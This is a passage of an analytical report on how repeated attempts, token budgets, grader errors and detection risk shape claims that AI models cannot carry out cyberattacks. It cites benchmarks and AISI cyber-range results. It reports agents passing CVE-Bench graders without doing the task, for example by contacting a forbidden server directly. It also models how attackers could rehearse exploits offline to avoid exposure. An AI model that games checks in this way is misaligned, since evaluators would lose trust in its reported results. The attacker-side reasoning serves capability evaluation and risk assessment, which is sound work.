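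The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Ten times as many attempts at a task produce ten times as many accepted results, with the same proportion of real ones. Suppose an attacker stops at the first accepted result and has no other way to test it. If p and f are both 1 percent, the chance of getting a working exploit is 32 percent with up to 50 attempts and 50 percent with up to 500, and it can never rise much further. Pass@k for the same task is 39 percent at 50 attempts and 99 percent at 500.

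A second check removes most of this problem. If it accepts only 1 percent of the failures that passed the first, the combined f is 0.01 percent and 99 percent of the results that pass both checks are real. For example, an attacker might use AddressSanitizer to find promising inputs and then try to develop each into an exploit against a copy with a planted flag. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is wrong if the same quirk makes both accept a failure.

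*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of false accepts on ordinary programming problems. It used each problem's standard tests as the verifier and a larger, hidden set of tests to check which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, especially on problems with poor tests. As a result, several of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

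They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does harm. They gave a correct accepted solution a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty, with no penalty for the attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Easy problems yield a correct solution within a few attempts. Later acceptances come mostly from hard problems, where a model is more likely to produce a wrong solution that passes than a correct one. So the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises across a suite as attempts increase, even though it stays constant for any single task.

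These limits apply only partly to hacking. Shipping faulty code harms a firm, whereas an attacker who runs a failed exploit on a private copy of the target loses only a little time and can try the next one. The attacker therefore has much less reason to stop sampling early. A check of a planted flag or a blockchain balance also wrongly accepts far fewer failures than a handful of unit tests. Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for verifiers that never accept a wrong answer, such as programs that check mathematical proofs. Their cap applies to attackers who must rely on a weak signal, or who can test a result only on a live target, where a failed attempt may give them away.

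### When the grader is wrong

Graders also accept failures, often because an agent satisfies the check without doing the task. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe several such faults in the first version of their benchmark. One attack goal was to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, and agents contacted it directly. An agent based on GPT-4o consistently passed one fairly complex task this way. After the researchers set the server to accept traffic only from the web application, success rates fell by up to 10 percent.

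A second fault affected nine tasks in which the agent had to extract information from a database by making it pause. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran. The new version requires the agent to retrieve specific data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percent. In two other tasks, the old grader counted a failed login as a success.

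An attacker gains nothing from these false successes, since no application was compromised. They make a model look more dangerous than it is, so they don't undermine an inability claim that rests on a low score. But they can badly distort pass@k. If a grader accepts 1 percent of failures at random, an agent that can never do a task will still appear to succeed at least once in 50 attempts 39 percent of the time. The figure will be higher if the agent has found a shortcut it can repeat.

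An evaluator who allows many attempts therefore has to check how each rare success came about. Automated judges can do much of this. Wang and colleagues had AI agents read the records of attempts that captured a flag and decide whether they had used the intended flaw. Human experts also judged 58 of the records. One AI judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other agreed on 56.

The opposite error, rejecting a real success, is worse for a claim of inability because it makes the model look weaker than it is. In *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, Bulanek (2026) reports that his agent claimed critical findings on several CVE-Bench targets but received failing grades because the grader returned a server error, which the test software recorded as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a company that sells security testing, and the findings his agent claimed may not have been working exploits. Still,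 an evaluator can easily check for this fault by counting grader errors separately from failed attacks. More attempts would not reveal it if the grader returns an error every time.

### When a person has to read every report

Some searches for vulnerabilities do not involve running the code, so there is no execution to observe. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gave OpenAI's o3 model source code from the Linux kernel and asked it to look for places where the code uses memory that it has already released. The model had no tools and ran no code, and each attempt produced a written report.

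Heelan began with a flaw he had already found by hand, in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw and told it to prefer reporting nothing over raising a false alarm. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times, and gave 28 false reports. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) So 8 of the 36 reports of a bug, or 22 percent, were real. Here p was about 8 percent, and f was about 30 percent, far higher than for any of the execution checks.

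Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the known flaw in 1 run out of 100. But while reading the other reports, he found a similar flaw that he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

Running the code might not have shown whether the report of the new flaw was true, because the flaw appears only when two connections use the same session and one logs off at the wrong moment for the other. Serebryany and colleagues note that AddressSanitizer sometimes catches errors that depend on timing like this, but is not guaranteed to. An agent that can run the kernel in a virtual machine, as those in ExploitGym could, might confirm such a flaw by triggering it, but the report could still be true if the agent failed to trigger it.

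Heelan had proposed a fix for the first flaw, and the report on the second showed him that it was inadequate. When he went back to the earlier reports, he found that o3 had already recognised the problem in some of them, but so many reports were false that he doubts he would have read each one carefully enough to notice. An attacker, too, would benefit only from findings they had the skill and patience to recognise. Heelan is an experienced vulnerability researcher who knew this code well, but the data analyst in Goemans and colleagues' example would have had little hope of telling the real reports from the false ones.

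## How much further attempts and longer runs add

An attacker who can recognise a working result benefits from another attempt only if the model has some chance of solving the task. That chance depends on the agent's tools, its instructions and how long it can work before the evaluator stops it. Experiments since 2024 have measured how much scores rise with more attempts and how much they rise with better or longer ones.

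### Twenty attempts without tools

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, includes small programs with memory errors. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with one input that triggered the error, without writing out any reasoning. All the models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt hacking in their present state.

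Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. They repeated it with the team's agent, Project Naptime, which lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Two of Naptime's design principles make repeated attempts useful. The system itself checks whether an input worked (perfect verification), and the model makes several independent attempts so that each can follow a different hypothesis (sampling). Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would work through several hypotheses in one attempt, but this was very inefficient.

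They first gave each model Meta's original prompt up to 20 times. These were bare attempts, with no tools and a single reply. They then ran Naptime up to 20 times, with at most 16 steps per attempt. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to write past the end of a block of memory and so make the program print a score it could not normally reach. The average results, where 1 is full marks, were:

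| Model | 1 bare attempt | 20 bare attempts | 1 Naptime attempt | 20 Naptime attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo did far better in one attempt with Naptime than in twenty without it, and ten Naptime attempts were enough for full marks. Its score of 0.20 without Naptime came entirely from partial successes worth half marks, which the model could earn if its input happened to have roughly the right length. It got half marks on about 40 percent of the tests and full marks on none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score without Naptime to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts the model made.

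A Naptime attempt contains at most 16 steps, so more replies alone do not explain why GPT-4 Turbo did better. But Naptime added tools and room to reason at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Naptime also did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because a weaker model struggles to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash initially did poorly because the instructions did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. Adding one sentence raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

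In a second group of tests, the model only had to crash the program. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.36 with one Naptime attempt and 0.76 with twenty. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs contained a check that crashed them whenever they read an unexpected character, which made the tests much easier than intended. After they removed it, the model scored 0.32 with one attempt and 0.55 with twenty. The unintended crash had raised the single-attempt score by only 0.04 but the twenty-attempt score by 0.21, so an evaluator who looked only at single-attempt scores would hardly have noticed the fault.

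On the corrected tests, with AddressSanitizer detecting the errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.26 with one bare attempt to 0.32 with ten, and was still 0.32 with twenty. Naptime attempts kept adding successes for longer. On the original tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts and 0.68 with 40. With a limit of 32 steps per attempt instead of 16, it scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, apparently on the same tests. Forty attempts of 16 steps and twenty of 32 have the same maximum number of steps in total, so in this case longer attempts helped more than additional ones.

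These models are long out of date, and the programs were tiny and always contained a bug. But the experiment shows why more attempts cannot make up for a poor agent. If an evaluator had found no full solution in a thousand bare attempts, the result would have revealed very little about what GPT-4 Turbo could do with a debugger.

### What $36 of computing power added

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker with a small budget could improve a working agent's results without outside help. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and the tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set based on a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed ten tasks that were impossible to solve, mostly because a server no longer existed, and divided the rest into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. With up to 20 rounds per attempt, the agent had a pass@1 of 58 percent on the test tasks. The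 attacker could use eight hours of computing time on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36.

Within that budget, the best methods improved the success rate by more than 40 percent, which means from 58 percent of the tasks to over 81 percent. Simply trying again achieved most of this. The table shows how many of the 36 tasks remained unsolved on average, both for independent attempts and for a method that rewrites the prompt after each failure:

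| Attempts per task | Unsolved with independent attempts | Unsolved with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

When attempts were independent, the second solved 3.6 more tasks and the tenth only 0.3 more. An agent with a 58 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt would almost certainly have solved all 36 within ten attempts. But about seven remained unsolved, so the agent's success rate on those tasks must have been very low or zero.

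To rewrite the prompt, the same model reads the log of the failed attempt and writes short advice on what to stop doing and what to try next. The scaffold adds this advice to the instructions for the next attempt. Wei and colleagues consider this the most dangerous of the five methods they tested, and they warn that pass@k from independent attempts does not capture it. That is true in principle, but the difference after ten attempts was only a third of a task, so ordinary pass@10 would have captured nearly all of this agent's improvement. The same budget also allowed 33 independent attempts but at most 15 with rewritten prompts. The ranking of the methods could easily change on another set of tasks.

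The researchers also trained the model on the 33 successful logs from its single attempt at the practice tasks. According to the main results, after five passes through this data the model outperformed the original on the test tasks for different numbers of attempts. However, the appendix lists slightly more unsolved tasks per run after training (16.8 against 16.2), which does not fit this result well. After ten passes, the model had a higher pass@1 on the practice tasks but a lower pass@k for large k on both the practice and test tasks.

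Longer training made the model's attempts more alike. On the test tasks, the average number of runs in which the agent repeated the same response until it ran out of rounds doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. An evaluator who picks the version of an agent with the best pass@1 may therefore get one that benefits less from repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues' results on temperature suggest the same problem.

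In another method, the model redesigned the procedure its scaffold followed. This reduced the number of unsolved tasks in a single run from 16.2 to 13.2. Unlike repeated sampling, such preparation can also help an attacker who gets only one try at the real target.

Repeated attempts still help much newer models, at least in defensive work. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 defensive security tasks, with an hour per attempt. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, had a pass@1 of 67.1 percent and a pass@4 of 79.2 percent. The three further attempts added 12 points, far less than the 32 they would have added if all the tasks had been equally difficult, but a gain that could carry a model near a threshold across it. These figures do not directly measure performance on attacks.

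### Raising the token limit

Evaluators usually stop an attempt after a certain number of tokens, rounds, minutes or dollars. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which tests agents on altered versions of CTF tasks, used five attempts per task, each limited to 200,000 tokens and three submissions. It set the token limit well above what models typically need to solve the original tasks. That limit is reasonable for comparing versions of a task at an affordable cost, but it cannot show which tasks a model would solve only with many more tokens.

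For a long time, longer runs made little difference. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many earlier models quickly stopped making progress because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed for models released from November 2025 onwards. Each organisation ran some of its private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular.

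AISI's budget of 50 million tokens covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its memory in every round. If the memory holds 100,000 tokens, the budget lasts for at most 500 rounds. A model can also read only a limited amount at once, so AISI used compaction, which replaces the older part of the memory with a summary. Without compaction, the memory would reach that limit long before the agent had used its budget.

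Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks within 50 million tokens but not within 10 million. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points for each of the four to five doublings, and it would take the model from well below the imaginary 20 percent threshold for an apprentice to well above it. But the next 5 points would need another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 after that another 100 million.

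Older models gained less from the larger budgets. AISI compared models with the same type of scaffold, so it attributes at least part of the difference to the models themselves, although it cannot say exactly how much. It also warns that it made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

In a later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, the latest models scored higher still with budgets of more than 100 million tokens. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated 80-percent time horizon, described earlier, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, which made progress in the field look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

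Hacking tasks that take human experts longer also tend to take AI models more tokens, although individual tasks vary a lot. For each of 78 tasks, AISI compared the time an expert would need with the fewest tokens any of 11 models used to succeed. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. Its rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If the power law gives tokens as a function of time, these examples rise faster than it allows, so the slope is uncertain until AISI publishes the full analysis.

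A token limit therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and more attempts under the same limit don't make them solvable. Suppose a model needs at least 30 million tokens to solve a task, as AISI found for the simulated company network "The Last Ones". With a limit of 10 million, the success rate p of each attempt is zero, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero for every k. A hundred attempts would use up to a billion tokens without solving the task, while one attempt with a limit of 50 million might solve it.

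### Still rising at 50 million tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's hacking results alongside new experiments in other fields. The hacking results covered ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 CTF tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The agent learned whether it had completed the task, as an attacker could by planting a flag on a private copy of the target.

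To decide whether a model was still improving at the limit, they compared its success rate with the full budget, y(cap), to its success rate with half the budget, y(cap/2):

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

The result, g, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the curve kept its slope. A curve counted as still rising if g was at least 1. All ten models met this condition on the CTF tasks.

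This threshold is low, since a value of 1 corresponds to a rise of only 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, so two that first succeeded in that range would be enough. The finding shows that no model had clearly reached its limit, but not that every model had much left to gain. The earlier result, that 8 percent of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, is better evidence that the effect is large.

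Newer models also reached higher success rates with the full budget, and they gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. A token limit that was more than enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for its successor.

#### Two successes in five

McFadyen and colleagues also examined whether newer models solve new tasks or solve the same ones more often. To exclude lucky successes, they count a task as reached only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. By this rule, newer models reached more of the CTF tasks, especially hard ones, and all ten models reached 27 of the 71.

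The rule suits a comparison between generations, and it also protects against a single grading error. For a claim of inability, though, it excludes many tasks that matter. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of its attempts, there is only an 8 percent chance that two or more of five attempts succeed. Yet an attacker with 20 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of two or more successes in five | Chance of at least one success in twenty |
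|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | 88 percent |
| 30 percent | 47 percent | over 99 percent |
| 50 percent | 81 percent | over 99 percent |

An evaluator who used this rule to list what a model cannot do would wrongly include many tasks that attackers could solve by persistence. The single successes that the rule discards are worth checking, because a real one shows that the model can do the task.

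### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, an attacker can make one long attempt or divide the tokens among several shorter ones. A long attempt leaves time to explore and correct mistakes. Short attempts give the agent more fresh starts, which help if it tends to commit early to a bad plan.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the whole budget with ten attempts that each used a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The comparison covered six models and five benchmarks, none of them about hacking:

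| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1 percent | 78.4 percent | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7 percent | 60.6 percent | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7 percent | 72.0 percent | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3 percent | 70.1 percent | 23 to 30 million tokens |
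| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5 percent | 65.3 percent | 9 to 10 million tokens |

Ten short attempts did much better than one long attempt on the two sets of questions, where the model only has to write an answer. On the other three benchmarks, where the agent has to use tools over many rounds, dividing the budget helped only slightly, and only when the total was large. When the total was below the figure in the last column, a tenth of it was too little for the agent to get far.

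The advantage of short attempts was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long one, though this is based on only twelve problems. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on TerminalBench. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand found that exploring several hypotheses within one attempt was very inefficient, but more recent models seem to be better at it.

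McFadyen and colleagues left out the hacking tasks because AISI had collected those results earlier and under slightly different conditions. Hacking tasks resemble TerminalBench more than a medical quiz, since the agent works on a computer and has to build on earlier steps. Short attempts might therefore help only a little, though hacking could differ in either direction. Dividing 50 million tokens into ten attempts of 5 million would lose most of the 8 percent of tasks that needed more than 10 million. But the fresh starts would gain some tasks that the agent solves only occasionally, and nobody has reported which effect is larger.

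The distinction between further attempts and longer runs is also blurred, because a long attempt can contain many tries. In the five-benchmark experiment, the agent could make up to 999 submissions per attempt, and after each one it was prompted to refine its answer or try something quite different. On TerminalBench, resubmitting raised the success rate by 10 points over the first submission. Some of the apparent benefit of longer runs may therefore come from trying again, which an attacker could also do with several shorter attempts.

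An attacker with enough money can make many long attempts, so both the number of attempts and the length of each matter for an inability claim. A report is incomplete if it says only that the model failed "in ten attempts" or gives only a limit of 50 million tokens.

### Why a curve goes flat

Some studies of hacking tasks have found that additional tokens stop helping far sooner than in AISI's tests. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both Cybench and InterCode. One model often hit the token limit, particularly on Cybench, but solved no more tasks when given more tokens.

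More attempts, however, would have helped. On InterCode, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and another model had mixed results on 39. Success on about half of the tasks therefore depended on how many times the agent tried, but an evaluator who saw only the flat token curve might have concluded that a larger budget was pointless.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) compared ten agents on ten CTF challenges and found that agents that used more tokens did not reliably do better. Average use ranged from 8.8 million to 58.1 million tokens per run, and the best agent completed 35 percent of the checkpoints on average. This does not contradict AISI's results. A weak model can waste tokens that a stronger one would not need, so a comparison between models cannot show how one model would do with a larger budget.

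A curve can level off because the model has reached its limit. In AISI's comparison, older models gained less than newer ones from the same budgets with the same type of scaffold, which is evidence of this. A better model might keep improving at budgets where a weaker one levels off.

The tasks can also make a curve flatten. The ten InterCode tasks that Wei and colleagues removed could not be solved with any budget, and an evaluator who left them in would have seen a ceiling unrelated to the model. All eleven agents in *CWE-bench* failed the same 20 of its 250 tasks in four attempts each. Those tasks may be very hard or faulty, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. A curve also flattens as it approaches 100 percent, because few unsolved tasks remain.

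When success rates level off, the most troublesome cause for an inability claim is the test setup, because an attacker can change it. Wei and colleagues found that their agent's single-attempt success rate on InterCode stopped rising at 40 rounds, although they allowed up to 80. In one of their examples, the agent repeated the same response from the fifth round until the end, so more rounds could not help, though starting a new attempt might.

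In their results on 200 harder tasks from NYU CTF, a university competition, raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds barely changed the average number of unsolved tasks, from 193.5 to 193.2, but many runs failed for a different reason. Failures at the round limit fell from 107 to about 73. Failures because the log no longer fitted into the model's memory rose from 8 to 32, and failures because the scaffold could not read the model's output rose from 41 to 61. This agent did not use compaction to shorten its log, so the flat result does not show that longer runs are useless on these tasks. Compaction might not have solved them either, since the model may have been too weak anyway.

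A rule for stopping runs can have a similar effect. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens, but they also ended a run if the model submitted at least three equivalent answers in a row. When the model received feedback on its submissions, about 99 percent of the failed runs ended this way rather than by using up their tokens. More tokens might not have produced new answers, in which case the rule only saved money, but the flat curve can't establish this because the runs stopped before using their full budget.

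Recording why each attempt ended helps an evaluator distinguish faults in the test setup from limits of the model. If many failures come from a full memory, an unreadable output or a stopping rule, the evaluator can fix the fault and run the tasks again. If the agent had working tools, time left and no obstacle in the scaffold, but failed in the same way on every attempt, the failures are much better evidence that the task is beyond the model.

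## When a failed attempt closes the way

The experiments described so far gave almost every attempt a clean copy of the target. Someone attacking a real system may not get a second clean start. The value of repeated attempts then depends on how often a failure ends the attack and whether the attacker can make most of the failed attempts elsewhere.

### Resettable and live targets

Wei and colleagues call a setting "non-stateful" if the target can be reset, such as a program stored on the attacker's own computer. They call it "stateful" if the target is live, such as a login page that locks, and they allow only one attempt in that setting.

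The same technique can be stateful or non-stateful, depending on whether the target records failures and reacts to them. Wei and colleagues mention malware that guesses passwords for network services as a non-stateful case, but their main example of a stateful case is a login that locks.

McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for tasks in which the agent's changes persist from one command to the next within a single run, as opposed to questions that need only a written answer. Their CTF tasks are stateful in this sense, but each of the five attempts per task started afresh, so the targets were resettable. A reader who assumed the other paper's meaning would wrongly conclude that an attacker gets only one try at a CTF task.

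### The chance of success before exposure

Between one attempt and unlimited attempts lie all the targets that tolerate some failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt closes the way for good with probability d. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and closes the way, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker can try again.

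An unnoticed failure leaves the attacker exactly where they were. If they keep going until something decisive happens, all that counts is whether success or exposure comes first. The chance that success comes first is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1 percent and d at 5 percent, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 4.95 percent chance of ending the attack. The attacker therefore has about a 17 percent chance (1/5.95) of succeeding before the attack ends. The chance of success is already 8 percent within ten attempts and 16 percent within fifty, so further attempts add little. On a resettable target, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed given enough attempts.

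In this example, the single-attempt figure of 1 percent is far too low, and the pass@500 figure of 99 percent is far too high.

| Success rate p | d = 1 percent | d = 5 percent | d = 20 percent | d = 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 92 percent | 69 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 17 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9 percent | 2 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent |

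The last column shows Wei and colleagues' single-attempt rule, which is correct only if every failure prevents further attempts. The formula has the same form as the one for false accepts because in both cases a more common event can prevent a rare success. Exposure hardly matters when p is much larger than d, but it removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts when p is much smaller.

Real defences are less regular than a constant d. A login page that locks on the fifth wrong password gives the attacker exactly five attempts, so the right measure is pass@5, or 4.9 percent if p is 1 percent. A lock that expires after an hour only slows the attacker down. The formula also assumes that a success goes unnoticed long enough to be useful, but an alert owner may cut off the intruder before then.

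Averaging d over many targets can mislead as badly as averaging p over many tasks. Suppose half of all targets are unwatched, so their d is zero, and on the other half each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending the attack. The average d is 5 percent, which would give a persistent attacker with p at 1 percent a 17 percent chance of success. But if that attacker picks a target at random, they will almost certainly succeed if it is unwatched and have a 9 percent chance if it is watched, so their overall chance is 55 percent.

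### Failing somewhere else

Attackers can avoid exposure by making their failed attempts away from the live target. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing power used to prepare an agent from the computing power used to run it. They argue that attackers facing a live target have to do as much as possible beforehand, for instance by gathering information about the target and building a duplicate to practise on.

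Practice can make the agent better in general, which raises p for the one live attempt. Their tests of live targets measured only this effect, using single attempts at ordinary CTF tasks that did not lock the agent out or react to its failures. They found that such preparation uses a lot of computing power, so an attacker with a small budget gains more from repeated tries, which a live target usually does not allow.

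A copy of the target's own software helps an attacker more, because the attacker can find a working exploit offline and use it once on the real system. Let t be the probability that an exploit that worked on the copy also works on the real target. The chance of success on the first live attempt is t multiplied by the verified best-of-k success rate on the copy. If p is 1 percent, an attacker with 500 rehearsals and a reliable verifier has a 99 percent chance of finding an exploit that works on the copy. If t is 50 percent, the first live attempt succeeds about half the time. Even if t is only 10 percent, that attempt is about ten times as likely to succeed as it would be without rehearsal. So where a copy exists, a claim that the live target is protected depends mainly on t, which Wei and colleagues did not measure.

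The value of t depends on what the copy leaves out. A copy of a company's network usually leaves out the accounts, settings, data and habits of the staff. Testing on a copy may show that an exploit works, but it seldom shows whether anyone would notice it, unless the attacker knows which monitoring tools the owner uses and can run them.

Professional test-builders run into the same limits. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists how it differs from a typical company's network. It had no real users, no cloud service for managing logins and none of the old equipment that firms accumulate. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly on simulated computers.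 A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. An attacker who has never been inside a company's network would probably build a less faithful copy. But this matters little to an attacker who needs to break only one program that anyone can download.

Another way to regain the lost attempts is to try once against each of many targets. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, a hundred targets give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Independence is a strong assumption, since one software update can protect all the targets and one victim can warn the others. The method also suits only an attacker who doesn't care which target is breached. That may be true of a criminal looking for any company to extort, but not of someone who wants to disrupt a particular city's water supply. A risk model should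 therefore specify whether the attacker needs one named target or any member of a group, because the same pass@1 implies very different risks in the two cases.

### Attacks with many steps

Breaking into a company usually takes a series of steps, such as getting onto one computer, finding a password there and using it to reach the next. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each. If a single failure ends the run, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent.

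How much work a successful attack takes depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack has 10 steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If the attacker has to start again from the first step after each failure, they need 9.3 runs on average. Each run lasts about 4.5 steps on average, so the total is about 42 step attempts. If the attacker can check each step and repeat only the one that failed, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average and the whole attack takes 12.5. The gap widens quickly as the number of steps grows. For 32 steps at the same success rate, restarting takes about 6,300 step attempts on average and retrying takes 40.

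An attacker can retry a single step only if they can tell whether it worked and their earlier progress survives. They can often tell, for example by checking whether a password opens the next computer. On a private copy, they can preserve their progress by saving the whole system's state after each step. On a live network, they may keep control of one computer while they work on the next. When they do, the target's persistent state helps the attacker as well as the defender, and the rule of one attempt per live target doesn't account for the attacker's benefit.

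On a live network, each failed step can also give the attacker away. The formula for exposure applies to each step in turn, and the attacker has to get through all of them. With a success rate of 80 percent per step and retries until success or exposure, the chances are:

| Chance d that a failed step ends the attack | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 5 percent | 88 percent | 67 percent |
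| 20 percent | 61 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 31 percent | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 11 percent | 0.1 percent |

Light monitoring that would barely slow a short attack can therefore stop most long ones, so a test without monitoring overstates an agent's chances most on long attacks.

The steps of a real attack differ in difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring each step's difficulty separately, on a scale based on human skill. Irregular, which sells such evaluations, acknowledges that the scale is subjective. The worked example is a published ten-step re-enactment of attacks by APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Moving to a second computer scores 3.4, while collecting data there scores 0.8.

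Concentrating the difficulty in one step makes an attacker less likely to finish, even if the chance of a clean run stays the same. Suppose nine steps always succeed and the tenth succeeds 11 percent of the time. The attacker fails about 8.3 times on average before succeeding, compared with 2.5 times when every step has an 80 percent chance. With d at 5 percent, the chance of finishing falls from 88 percent to 71 percent. An attacker would benefit most from rehearsing the difficult step offline, if they can copy the part of the system it involves.

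Irregular also scores operational security, which includes stealth. It calls this the main factor that compounds the difficulty of other work, but in its formula stealth adds little to a step's score when the technical work is harder. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for stealth gets 3.2 in total. In the APT29 example, stealth made almost no difference to the two hardest steps. However, these scores measure difficulty for a person and cannot be converted into values of d.

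### "The Last Ones"

AISI tests agents on multi-step attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for the purpose. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, "The Last Ones", as a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack starts after the intruder has gained initial access and takes 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

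AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

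Twenty attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The results for GPT-5.5 are similarly uncertain. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier figure of 2 completions in 10, while AISI's post in May gives 3 in 10.

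Small improvements at each step can also greatly increase the number of completed runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got past each step 96.3 percent of the time, including any retries, would complete 30 percent of runs. At 98.4 percent, it would complete 60 percent. A model that never finishes the range may therefore be only slightly less reliable at each step than one that often does.

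AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Across the models it tested, the average number of completed steps kept rising between 10 million and 100 million tokens. For several models, however, the averages up to 10 million tokens come from 10 or 15 runs, while those beyond that point come from only five and are less certain.

The two analyses of Mythos Preview differ on whether it had reached its limit. AISI found that the first checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested the newer checkpoint and found that its average had levelled off at a high level, short of the full 32 steps. The oldest of their five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had also levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The other three were still improving.

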